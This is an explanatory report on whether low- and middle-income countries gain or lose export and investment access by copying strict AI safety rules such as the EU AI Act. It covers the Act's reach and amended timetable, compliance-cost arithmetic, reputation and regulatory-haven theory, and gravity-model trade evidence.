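# Whether strict AI safety rules help or hurt developing economies' access to markets and capital

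## What it means for a country to adopt foreign AI safety rules

Governments in developing economies, meaning those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, have to decide whether to copy richer jurisdictions' AI safety rules into their own law. In practice these are mostly the rules of the European Union, whose AI Act is the most elaborate law of its kind and also binds many suppliers outside Europe. Supporters expect foreign buyers and investors to put more trust in a country whose firms follow familiar rules. Opponents expect the costs to fall on small local firms, many of which will never sell to Europe. There is hardly any direct evidence for or against either view, because the Act's heaviest duties for AI applications do not yet apply. Economists and lawyers therefore argue mostly from older cases such as product standards, quality certificates and data protection law.

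Most of the trade at stake is in services. Egypt has an established industry that handles business processes for foreign clients, Nigerian technology companies increasingly sell digital services across borders, and Kenya has long experience with mobile money and digital credit. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) covers these three countries and South Africa, all of which have sizeable banking, fintech or technology sectors that increasingly use AI. Data labelling, which means tagging images or text so that other companies can train models on them, is another export. The capital at stake includes the venture funding that young technology companies depend on and data centres, which foreign companies often build through foreign direct investment (investment that gives a foreign owner lasting control or influence over a business).

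### Standards, regulations and proof

A *standard* is a published specification for a product, process or management system, and it is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the dimensions and locks of shipping containers in the 1960s, so a crane in Rotterdam can now lift a container packed in Shanghai. A *technical regulation* is a product or process requirement that a law makes mandatory, such as a limit on lead in the paint on toys. *Conformity assessment* is the testing, auditing or certification that shows a product or firm meets a requirement, such as a laboratory test that measures the lead in a toy's paint.

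*Harmonisation* means that two or more jurisdictions adopt the same requirements. EU countries share one rule on charging ports, so the same cable fits a new phone bought in Lisbon or Warsaw. Under *mutual recognition*, jurisdictions keep different requirements but accept each other's tests, certificates or rules. For example, many countries let visitors drive on a licence from home, even though the driving test there is different.

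Poorer countries tend to find it harder to prove compliance with a rule than to copy its text. Proving compliance depends on *quality infrastructure*, which consists of a country's standards bodies, laboratories, auditors and accreditors (the organisations that check the auditors). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* found that in 94 percent of low-income countries the national standards body also takes part in conformity assessment. In lower-middle-income countries that work can bring in nearly 40 percent of the body's revenue. ISO's guidelines call for separating standard-setting from conformity assessment, and a foreign buyer has some reason to doubt a certificate from a body that relies on income from issuing them.

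### Three ways a foreign rule arrives

People often use "adopting" foreign rules to mean three acts that have different decision-makers and costs. For example, a company in Nairobi might sell credit scores to banks.

Regulators in an importing market can tighten their own rules. If the EU sets new duties for credit-scoring software, a Kenyan company is subject to them once a Dutch bank relies on its scores, whatever the Kenyan parliament does. The duties do not affect a competitor that serves only Kenyan banks.

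An exporting firm can choose to comply with a foreign rule. The Nairobi company may rebuild its testing and records because the Dutch bank wrote the EU's requirements into the contract, or because its managers hope to win a Belgian bank as their next customer. It can also drop its European business if compliance costs more than the sales are worth.

A government can also make the foreign rule binding on everyone in the country. Local companies then have to pay to comply even if they have no European sales to offset the expense. In return, they may get a better product, or more trust from local customers and foreign investors.

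The World Bank's examples show why it matters whether an importing market tightens its rules or a government aligns its own rules with international standards. The EU tightened its rules with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions behind certain imports. Exporters have to measure and verify emissions plant by plant, and where they cannot, the EU applies default values that can overstate those emissions. The World Bank warns that the scheme threatens to widen the divide between rich and poor countries, and singles out Mozambique, which sends nearly 90 percent of its aluminium to the EU. It is much more favorable to governments that align their domestic rules with international standards, since firms then need no separate version of a product for export. But it says countries whose firms cannot yet comply should adapt the standard first, because strict mandatory rules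 can drive small producers out of business, as dairy safety rules do when only large industrial producers can afford them.

Evidence about one way that firms come under a safety rule does not easily apply to another. If a rich market's new rule cut imports from Africa, that would not show that an African country would lose exports by adopting the same rule. Similarly, a study of firms that chose to get a foreign certificate cannot show what happens to firms whose government requires one, since the firms that volunteered presumably expected to gain.

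Adopting foreign rules at home also does not, by itself, open the foreign market. Article 2 of the AI Act, which defines whom the law covers, contains no exemption for suppliers from countries with a matching law. In data protection, the EU can issue an *adequacy decision*, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent, so even if Kenya copied it word for word, the Nairobi company would still have to satisfy the European rules separately, though it would already have done much of the work.

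The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularized the term *Brussels effect* for the spread of EU rules abroad. In its *de facto* form, firms apply the EU's rules to everything they sell because that is simpler than running two versions, as Apple and Google did with much of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. In its *de jure* form, governments copy the rules into their own law, as Brazil did with its data protection law of 2020. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) lists Bradford's conditions for the effect. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and an inclination to set high standards. Producers must also be unable to take their business elsewhere (inelasticity) and must find it costly to separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell in the rest of the world (non-divisibility).

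Crum doubts that AI rules will follow the GDPR's path, because the risks of AI are far less certain than those of data processing, the market may not settle around a few giant firms, and much of the Act prescribes procedures whose content is still open. He expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another, with the EU as one influence among several. This is a forecast, and he says it is too soon to test it empirically. Non-divisibility also looks doubtful for the firms at issue here. An outsourcing company can often run one configuration of a system for a German client and a cheaper one for everybody else, and if it does, the foreign rule affects only its work for the German client.

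### What counts as a stringent rule

In this report, a strict AI safety rule is a legal requirement that makers or users of an AI system test it, document it, supervise it or submit it to assessment, with penalties for noncompliance. The definition excludes voluntary principles and national AI strategies. "Safety" has a broad meaning here. The EU's law aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers unfair hiring software as well as dangerous machines.

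The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. High-risk systems include those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging whether someone may have a loan. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as medical devices. Chatbots and generators of synthetic images face lighter rules that require disclosure. The Act places no requirements on other systems, which the Commission estimated at 85 percent of the total when it prepared the law, according to its published answers to questions about the Act.

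Most of the duties for a high-risk system belong to its *provider*, the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks over the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Article 16 also requires a quality management system, a conformity assessment before sale, a signed declaration, the CE mark and registration. Under Article 22, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of hiring and credit tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, while outside assessors are needed mainly for biometric systems and regulated products. An African software company selling a hiring or credit tool therefore avoids a European auditor's fees, but has no independent certificate to show a wary customer. *Deployers*, the organisations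 that use a system in their work, have fewer duties.

Fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and smaller firms face the lower of the two. Much of the *compliance cost*, meaning what a firm pays to meet a rule and prove that it has, is the same no matter how many clients the firm has.

Separate duties apply to *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Under *Article 53*, their developers must keep technical documentation, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers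 of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially (deliberately try to make them misbehave), report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Few companies in poorer countries train models of that size, but many build on them and benefit from the duty to inform. A start-up in Lagos, for example, can expect documentation from its supplier that it would have little power to demand alone.

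Some other jurisdictions have passed laws specifically for the most capable, or "frontier", models. California and New York did so in 2025, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for high-impact uses and safety duties for very large models.

### How the Act reaches suppliers abroad

The Act applies to any provider that places a system or a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses the system's output. Lawmakers had outsourcing in mind, and Recital 22 describes a European company that contracts work to an operator abroad, who runs a high-risk system there and sends back only the results. Without the clause on output, a European bank could escape the law by having its loan applicants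 scored in another country.

It is unclear how far the clause reaches. The law firm White & Case pointed out in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) that the recital covers output the supplier intends for use in the EU, while the binding article mentions only use, not intent. If a recruitment agency in Accra ranks candidates for a Ghanaian client, and the client forwards the ranking to its Paris office, the agency is probably outside the law under the recital's wording but may be inside it under the article's. Okoro and Radeljić list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

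They also argue that the Act can affect firms it does not legally cover. A firm outside its scope may find the Act's requirements in a client's contract, or need evidence of how it governs its AI to keep European business. Investors and its own regulator may also question it. Several of the sectors at stake are exposed in this indirect way. A company that only labels data supplies no AI system, but its customers must account for how they prepared their training data and will ask it for that information. A data-centre operator that only rents out computing power is not among the operators Article 2 lists, so AI rules can affect that investment only through tenants' demand or investors' general view of the country.

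### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the dates of these stages through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
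| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

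Okoro and Radeljić, like much guidance for exporters, give August 2026 as the start of important high-risk duties, but the amended Article 113 postpones them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the delay is narrower than some headlines suggested, because the rules on general-purpose models and most of the disclosure rules kept their original dates. A Kenyan firm whose chatbot talks to customers in Spain already has to make sure they know it is a machine.

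High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their makers significantly change the design, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This favours suppliers already established in Europe over a company from a developing economy that enters the market in 2028.

The amendment's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national assessment bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. The standards matter a good deal to distant suppliers because a provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has published in its official journal for this purpose, is legally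 presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

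## Economic theory of why strict rules can raise or lower exports and investment

Firms pay to comply with a rule before they earn anything from it. Some economists think strict rules will help exporters because foreign buyers or investors will more than repay this cost. Others expect small firms to close and investors to move to countries with looser rules.

### How the cost falls on firms of different sizes

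Compliance cost has a fixed part, such as writing procedures and paying an auditor, and a part that grows with sales, such as paying staff to review a system's decisions. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of its 2025 report on standards, gives an average fixed cost of about US$425,000 per firm, based on research on exporters facing foreign technical regulations. Spread over five years without interest, that is $85,000 a year. The example below uses this number, but all its inputs are illustrative, and an AI law could cost much more or much less.

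Suppose a software company has an operating margin of 20 percent of sales, and compliance adds costs worth 2 percent of sales. Its margin falls to 18 percent, and it must also find the $85,000. If S stands for annual sales and a voluntary certificate raises them by a fraction g, the certificate pays when

0.18 × (1 + g) × S − 85,000 > 0.20 × S

If the certificate raises sales by 30 percent, it increases profit for firms that were selling more than $2.5 million a year. If it raises sales by 10 percent, it never increases profit, because 18 percent of the higher sales is 19.8 percent of the original sales, which is less than the company earned before. Smaller firms need a larger percentage increase in sales to break even. A company with $10 million of sales needs an increase of about 16 percent, but one with $1 million needs 58 percent.

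The decision changes if the importing market requires compliance, because a firm that refuses loses all its sales there. Complying then pays whenever 18 percent of those sales exceeds $85,000, which happens above about $472,000 a year, even if sales do not grow. It would therefore make sense for the company with $1 million of sales to comply with the foreign regulation even though it would turn down the voluntary certificate, but its annual profit would still fall from $200,000 to $95,000.

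A domestic law can wipe out the profit of a firm that sells only at home. For example, a firm with $400,000 in annual sales would go from an $80,000 profit to a $13,000 loss. The law costs this firm 23 percent of its sales, compared with less than 3 percent for a domestic competitor with $10 million in sales. The small firm could raise its prices, but it will lose customers if it raises them much more than the large one does.

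These results leave out interest and so understate the cost of complying. A firm that borrows the $425,000 at 15 percent and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays about $127,000 a year. It needs about $704,000 of sales in the foreign market, rather than $472,000, to make complying worthwhile. The World Bank lists limited access to finance among the main reasons why firms in poorer countries are slow to adopt standards.

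Exporters may favour a domestic law that would ruin their smaller competitors. If a company already complies for its European clients and also has $400,000 of domestic sales, the law adds only about $8,000 a year to its costs, compared with $93,000 for a firm that sells only at home. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies bound by the EU's AI rules will lobby for the same rules at home "to level the playing field". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same behaviour among global firms, whose spending on compliance becomes a barrier to new competitors. Exporters' support for a strict law is therefore weak evidence that it would benefit the whole economy.

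### What foreign buyers cannot see

A bank in Amsterdam cannot tell from a demonstration whether a Kenyan company's credit-scoring software will treat applicants fairly. A certificate can signal quality to the bank if good suppliers find it easier to get than bad ones do. The World Bank thinks standards bring larger benefits in developing countries for this reason.

A safety certificate is valuable as a signal because some suppliers lack it. If Kenya required every AI supplier to hold one, a Dutch bank could no longer use it to choose between two Kenyan suppliers, although it might think better of Kenyan suppliers in general. Signalling therefore supports voluntary certificates, while the argument for a law depends on the reputation that a country's firms share.

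In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by what the group did in the past. The group's past can therefore weaken or strengthen each member's incentive to behave well. Bai, Gazze and Wang, in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used firms' export records and official inspection reports to study China's 2008 dairy contamination scandal. Exports by the contaminated firms fell 84 percent relative to the trend in Chinese industry, and the damage to firms with clean products was 64 percent as large. The clean firms could not have prevented this on their own, which gives a government some reason to set a minimum standard for all firms. The study does not test whether a stricter rule would have averted the scandal.

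*Improving "National Brands"* (Cagé and Rouzet, 2014) shows how a country's bad reputation can last. In its model, buyers pay a new exporter a price based on the average quality of its country's exports, and they learn the true quality of its goods only over time. Better goods cost more to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers expect a country's goods to be worth $350, that each unit costs $200 plus half its true worth to make, and that buyers learn the true worth after one sale. Each exporter expects to make three sales.

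- Goods worth $200 cost $300 to make. Their maker earns $50 on the first sale and then quits.
- Goods worth $450 cost $425. Their maker loses $75 on the first sale and earns only $25 on each of the next two, so it never starts exporting.
- Goods worth $1,000 cost $700. Their maker loses $350 at first, then earns $300 twice, so it exports.

The country exports poor goods and excellent ones, while firms of middling quality stay out. Their absence keeps the average quality of exports low, so buyers offer newcomers a price too low for these firms to enter. A minimum standard can break this trap by excluding the worst exporters, which raises the price that buyers will offer a newcomer. Cagé and Rouzet mention Japan after the Second World War, where companies and the government tried to shed the country's reputation for cheap goods by imposing strict quality norms and forming export cartels that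 guaranteed quality.

Their model has limits when applied to AI laws. A moderate improvement in reputation fades, and only a jump large enough to bring in many middling firms lasts, so a law that foreign buyers hardly notice would achieve little. The exporting country also loses the profits of the firms it shuts out, and may do best with a standard below the level that is ideal for the world as a whole. More importantly, the model assumes that every firm exports and that the government pays for inspections. It therefore leaves out the $85,000 a year that an honest firm might spend to prove its compliance, and the small domestic firms that a standard could bankrupt. The model supports quality control of exports much better than it supports a law that covers all firms.

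### One product version or two

According to the World Bank, aligned rules save exporters the expense of making a second version of a product. Whether they do depends on what the country would do otherwise. If Kenya has no AI law, a Nairobi company can already sell its European version at home, so copying the EU's law saves it nothing. But if Kenya is going to regulate credit scoring anyway, copying the EU's rule would cost the company less than a Kenyan rule that conflicts with it.

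The same reasoning applies to foreign companies that sell in Kenya. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule and companies respond. According to their summary, companies can comply, evade the rule or withdraw from the market, and regulators can pursue evaders or tolerate them. Withdrawal is a bigger danger for small markets. On the illustrative numbers above, a foreign supplier with $300,000 of sales in a country would leave rather than meet a unique local rule, because its 18 percent margin would bring in only $54,000 and compliance would have a fixed cost of $85,000. A copy of the European rule might cost it little extra, provided that the local regulator accepts its European paperwork. A small country that wants strict rules therefore has good reason to copy them from a larger market and practise mutual recognition.

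Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot (2012), in *North-South Standards Harmonization and International Trade*, worry that selling a single version of a product everywhere can reduce trade among developing countries. They expect exporters in poorer countries to apply a rich market's rules to everything they make, as in the *de facto* Brussels effect. This raises quality, but it also raises costs and makes the product too expensive for customers in poorer countries, so exports shift away from neighbours and towards the rich market. For example, a Nairobi company that adds human reviewers and detailed logs for a Dutch bank might lose a small Ugandan lender to a cheaper competitor. They expect a smaller effect if countries harmonise on international standards, because a product built to a European standard does not necessarily get into the United States more easily.

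Rules in a large market can also raise costs in countries that haven't adopted them. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor 2004) reviews a model by McAusland in which firms in two countries buy a component that is cheaper to make in large quantities. When the larger country requires a cleaner but less productive version, firms in the smaller country buy it too, because the old version has become expensive to make for them alone. They lose more than their competitors in the larger country, but only because McAusland assumes the clean version suits them worse. A Lagos start-up that builds on a foreign AI model might be in a similar position if the developer designs one model to meet European rules and sells it everywhere.

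All these arguments are weaker when a second version is cheap to produce, as it often is in software and outsourcing. Aligning rules then saves a company less money, but the company also has less reason to charge its poorer customers more.

### Whether investors trust the rules to last

*The Politics of Foreign Direct Investment into Developing Countries* (Büthe and Milner, 2008) starts from the risk that a government will change the rules after a foreign company has invested. Before a company builds a data centre, for example, the government has a strong incentive to offer good terms. Afterwards the company cannot leave without a large loss, so the government may be tempted to raise taxes, change regulations or enforce the law selectively. Investors can foresee this, and may stay away even from a government that means well. A government can therefore attract more investment if it can limit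 its own power to change the terms later.

Büthe and Milner argue that international agreements do this better than domestic laws, which governments can often change easily. A government that breaks a trade agreement breaks a promise to other states, which can punish it. Agreements also make the promise public, and the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of members' policies help outsiders check that governments are keeping it.

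The commitment argument supports predictable rules more than strict ones. Büthe and Milner write about promises to interfere less in markets, and a strict AI law interferes more. An investor might still prefer a known, demanding rule to an uncertain one, particularly if the investor already follows that rule in Europe. But a parliament that copies the EU's AI Act without a treaty can repeal its own law the following year. The argument applies better to countries that accept foreign rules by treaty, such as Morocco, whose trade agreement with the EU provides for cooperation in using EU rules on standards and quality control.

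### The flight to looser rules

The *regulatory-haven hypothesis* is the idea that regulated business moves to countries with lax rules. Economists developed it for pollution, and Taylor sets it out as a chain of steps. People in rich countries want a cleaner environment and can afford it, so their governments regulate more strictly. Strict rules raise the cost of producing polluting goods, so when trade opens up, production moves to poorer countries, where rules are looser and production is cheaper. The move changes incomes and pollution in both places, which can lead governments to revise their rules and start the process again.

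Taylor separates this hypothesis from the weaker *haven effect*, in which a country that tightens its rules on a good exports less of it or imports more. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills, infrastructure and much else also determine where firms produce. A government considering a strict AI law needs to consider only the effect, not the hypothesis. Researchers have mostly tested both claims on pollution rather than AI.

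*Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (2006), a book chapter with the same title as Taylor's article, says a pollution haven may arise if countries' rules differ, capital can move, and firms can relocate and still sell to the same customers. In the three-country model in *Pollution Havens* (2022), good access to a strictly regulated market draws polluting production to a less regulated country. German buyers can then import goods that are expensive to make in Germany.

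The last condition largely fails for sales to European customers, because the EU's AI Act still covers a company that moves from Berlin to Nairobi and keeps selling to them. Rules that apply where a product is used can even reverse the prediction. Taylor notes that when pollution comes from using a good, as with cars, tight regulation can give a country an advantage in exporting that good.

A domestic law could still drive work away, depending on its scope. The AI Act also covers deployers located in the EU, wherever their clients are. If Kenya copied that clause, an outsourcing centre in Nairobi that screened job applicants for an American company would have European-style duties even if its client had none. The company could send the work to Kampala instead. A Kenyan law limited to systems that affect people in Kenya would not give the company that reason to move the work.

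AI companies have used the haven argument in politics. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, will push AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this warning but doubts it, and describes "regulatory clarity" as often a euphemism for minimal oversight. It also calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth, so China's success is poor evidence that developers need lax rules. Lancieri and colleagues take the incentive more seriously, and think the United States' turn to lighter regulation in 2025 may encourage companies to move there. A poor country trying to attract AI companies with lax rules would be competing with a country that has far more capital and computing power.

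### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, another part of the 2025 report, turns several of these arguments into advice on timing, called "adapt, align, author". It recommends that countries adapt international standards where firms cannot yet comply, align domestic rules with international ones as capacity grows, and take a growing part in writing international standards. A country can be at different stages in different industries. Ethiopia, for example, writes standards for its local grain, teff, while it adapts standards in other fields.

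A country can adapt standards only for its home market, because foreign buyers will not relax their requirements. The World Bank therefore recommends a dual regime, in which exporters meet international standards and domestic firms meet adapted ones. In the example above, the exporter would pay its $85,000 a year, while the firm with $400,000 of domestic sales would pay less. The World Bank cites efforts in Kenya to write simpler farming requirements that still lead smallholders towards export quality.

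The World Bank warns that its own advice to adapt rules could let local industry capture the process and water them down. The weakened rules are then hard to reverse and can lock the country into low quality. This risk is serious because a handful of well-connected firms dominate the formal private sector in many developing countries. The World Bank therefore calls adaptation a second-best option, for use only when a country cannot raise firms' capacity to comply. But regulators rely heavily on firms' own accounts of what they can manage, which firms have an interest in understating. *Tiered standards*, which set several levels of strictness within one international framework, may help by making the next level visible from the start.

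A weak regulator can be captured whether its rules are strict or loose. The World Bank warns that standards beyond a country's capacity lead to uneven enforcement, corruption and market concentration. An official who could shut down almost any small firm for noncompliance can ask for bribes, and a large firm that can comply gains when the rules are enforced against its competitors.

Poor countries find writing the standards the hardest stage. Low-income countries take part in 7 percent of ISO's active technical committees, compared with 84 percent for high-income countries. They send an average of nine delegates a year to ISO meetings, compared with 525 for advanced economies. For AI, the World Bank cites reports that some large technology companies join the national standards bodies of several countries, each of which has one vote internationally, and hire local consultancies where they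 have no office. So a country could, in good faith, copy an AI standard that foreign companies had shaped through its own standards body.

### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories overlap on total exports, which could rise under several of them, but they differ on who gains and which flows change.

| Mechanism | Who gains | Which flows shift | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from a voluntary certificate | Certified firms, especially those unknown to buyers | Certified firms' exports rise | Gain only if they can afford the certificate |
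| Shared reputation | Exporters of decent quality, certified or not | Exports rise to many markets, and the worst exporters drop out | Good ones start exporting |
| One product version | Firms that already sell to the strict market | Exports to that market rise, perhaps at the expense of poorer neighbours | Little gain if they sell only at home |
| Commitment | Owners of assets that are hard to move | Long-term investment rises, more after a treaty than after a domestic law | May gain as suppliers |
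| Fixed costs | Large firms | Fewer firms export, even if total exports hold up | Close, avoid growth or leave the formal economy |
| Regulatory haven | Countries with looser rules | Regulated work and investment move abroad | Lose clients who move |

Signalling and shared reputation differ most clearly in their effects on firms without a certificate. If a country's uncertified exporters do better after others in their industry get certified, reputation is spreading. If they lose business to the certified firms, the certificate is mostly shifting sales between firms in the country, and making it compulsory would remove much of its value.

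The commitment and haven theories predict opposite changes in investment after a country tightens its rules. Data centres and outsourcing centres should also respond differently, since outsourcing work is far easier to move abroad than a data centre. If outsourcing fell while investment in data centres held steady, that would fit the haven theory, unless demand for outsourcing was falling everywhere. Comparing the country with similar neighbours that did not change their rules would help rule that out.

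## Trade between countries after standards change

Governments that copy foreign safety rules often hope their firms will sell more abroad. Economists have tested whether this happens with older rules, for products such as machinery, clothing and peanuts, by comparing trade between countries before and after the rules changed. The AI-related exports at stake are mostly services, which customs records leave out. The World Bank notes that regulation's effects on trade in services are harder to measure.

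### The gravity equation

Most of these economists use the *gravity equation*, named after Newton's law. It predicts that two countries trade more when their economies are large and less when they are far apart. In its simplest form,

exports from A to B = k × (size of A × size of B) ÷ (distance)^d

where k and d are numbers that economists estimate from trade data. They can add other influences, such as a shared language, and then check whether countries with a common rule trade more than the equation predicts. In the 2012 working paper by Disdier and colleagues, d is 0.59 for exports from poorer to richer countries, so trade is about a third lower when the distance doubles. A shared language goes with about 50 percent more trade.

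The simple equation can mislead because countries choose whom they sign agreements with. France and Morocco would trade heavily without any agreement, thanks to business and family ties that no statistic fully measures. An economist who compares them with a pair that has neither ties nor an agreement may mistake the effect of the ties for an effect of the agreement. The usual remedy is to add *fixed effects*, which are separate constants for each country and each pair:

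exports from A to B in year t = e^(a + b + c + β × rule)

Here *a* is a constant for country A in year t that accounts for anything that affected all of A's exports that year, such as a bad harvest. The constant *b* does the same for B's imports. The constant *c* accounts for lasting features of the pair's relationship, including distance, language and history. The variable "rule" is 1 in years when the two countries share the rule and 0 otherwise. So β measures how much trade between them changed after they adopted the rule, compared with each country's trade with everyone else. The percentage change is e^β − 1. If β is −0.26, for example, trade is 23 percent lower, because e^−0.26 is 0.77.

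Without fixed effects for country pairs, Disdier and colleagues estimated that an agreement between a rich and a poorer country raised the poorer country's exports to its partner by 36 percent (β = 0.31). When they added fixed effects for each pair and for each country in each year, β fell to −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that such agreements mostly join countries that already traded a lot.

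The constant for each exporter in each year makes it hard to measure how a domestic AI law affects total exports. If Kenya copied the EU's AI Act in 2028, the law would apply to all Kenyan suppliers at once, so its effect on Kenya's total exports would be included in the constant for Kenya in 2028, along with the effects of that year's exchange rate and elections. Economists could still estimate whether the law made exports to Europe grow faster than exports to Uganda, but not whether it raised Kenya's exports overall.

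### Harmonising with a richer partner

Disdier and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when a poorer country takes on a richer one's rules. They studied 43 trade agreements between rich ("Northern") and poorer ("Southern") countries, using trade data for every third year from 1991 to 2006. By 2006, 21 of the agreements had a clause on harmonising technical regulations. Some of these clauses, such as the one in the EU-Morocco agreement, steer the Southern partner towards the Northern partner's regional standards. Others, such as the one in the EU-Mexico agreement, refer to international standards.

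On average, harmonisation clauses were associated with slightly higher Southern exports to the North, though the result was only marginally significant. The results were much clearer when the two kinds of clause were separated. Clauses that promoted regional standards were associated with 23 percent less trade (a coefficient of −0.26), and clauses that promoted international standards with 38 percent more (+0.32). Both figures are relative to agreements that promoted neither kind of standard, which had a coefficient of −0.15. Comparing either kind of agreement with no agreement at all therefore requires adding −0.15 to its coefficient.

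| What the agreement promotes | Sum of coefficients | Southern exports to the Northern partner, compared with no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of standard | −0.15 | 14 percent lower |
| Regional standards | −0.15 − 0.26 = −0.41 | 34 percent lower |
| International standards | −0.15 + 0.32 = +0.17 | 19 percent higher |

The +0.32 therefore overstates the gain from international standards by about a factor of two, and the −0.26 understates the loss from regional standards. Disdier and colleagues did not test whether the sums differ from zero, and given the margins of error on each part, the 19 percent gain may well be statistically indistinguishable from zero. All these figures come from the 2012 working paper. In the 2015 journal article, they again conclude that harmonising on regional standards reduces developing countries' exports to the North.

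They attribute the loss to the cost of meeting a rich market's standards, which some exporters cannot afford, but they had no data on firms' costs. The result also rests on few cases, since only six agreements in 2006 promoted regional standards alone, and these covered 3.8 percent of the North's imports from the South. Anything else that changed between these partners after they signed, such as new Chinese competition in clothing, would also affect the coefficient. The positive result may depend heavily on a few big exporters, because in 1999 just two agreements that promoted international standards covered 12.1 percent of the North's imports from the South. The label "Southern" is also loose, since ten of the 43 agreements have Israel, Singapore or South Korea as the Southern partner, and none of the three was poor in 2006.

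Their other main finding is that when a Southern exporting country had harmonised its rules with the North, its sales to other Southern countries were about 16 percent lower (a coefficient of −0.18), in addition to any effect of the agreement itself. They found no significant effect when only the importing country had harmonised. This fits their prediction that exports would shift away from poorer neighbours.

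This second estimate, for trade among Southern countries, is weaker than the first. It includes constants for countries and years but not for pairs of countries, and the lack of pair constants was part of the reason trade agreements at first appeared to raise trade by 36 percent. The effect was also marginally significant when only the exporter had an agreement with the North, and insignificant when both countries had one.

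### Whose standard it is, and who already meets it

Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson (2009), in *Help or Hindrance?*, found a similar difference between regional and international standards when they studied the importer's standards. Using a database of EU product standards, they found that those that did not match ISO's reduced African exports of textiles and clothing, while those that did were less restrictive. This is a weaker result than the gain Disdier and colleagues estimated. The European standards bodies are still writing most of the standards that will support the AI Act, and African suppliers have a stake in how closely those standards follow ISO's.

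An international standard can increase trade for some countries and hinder it for others. In *International Standards and International Trade*, Clougherty and Grajek (2014) studied how trade varied with how widely firms in each country had adopted ISO 9000, a family of standards for how a firm organises and checks the quality of its work. The standard increased trade between pairs of countries by signalling quality and giving buyers and sellers a common language. Countries with many certificates, most of them European, gained the most. For countries with few certificates, the cost of complying made the standard a trade barrier.

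This is a closer precedent for AI law than most product standards, since the AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Poorer countries may find it hard to move from the losing group to the winning group. According to the World Bank, Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for ISO standards, compared with about 12,000 in Germany. Requiring certificates by law would not by itself increase the number of auditors.

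*No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) gives the largest recent estimate. Schmidt and Steingress traced more than a million voluntary standards through the national bodies that released them, and recorded when two countries accredited the same one. Their trade data cover 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging economies from 1995 to 2014. On average, the release of a harmonised standard raised trade in the products it covered by 0.59 percent. That is small, but such releases affected more than 40 percent of the trade flows in their data every year. They estimate that the releases together added 0.30 percentage points a year to the growth of world trade, five times the contribution of tariff cuts.

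Schmidt and Steingress used French customs records to see which exporters gained after standards changed. The largest quarter of firms increased their export sales by 1.1 percent, while the rest had no significant gain, and the number of exporters did not change significantly. They attribute this to the fixed cost of adapting products, which only big firms can recover. A small company in Lagos is unlikely to do better than a small French one. The standards they studied were also voluntary, so their data would not show the losses that a compulsory rule might cause small firms.

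### Countries left outside

The EU's AI Act is one law in place of what could have been 27 national ones. A company in Nairobi therefore needs to learn only one set of rules, but those rules may be stricter than most EU countries would have chosen. In *Regionalism in Standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2004) studied the same trade-off for 24 earlier EU directives, which set essential safety requirements for products such as toys, machinery, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act uses much the same legal design. Chen and Mattoo tracked trade in manufactured goods among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001 and counted how many directives applied to each industry in each year.

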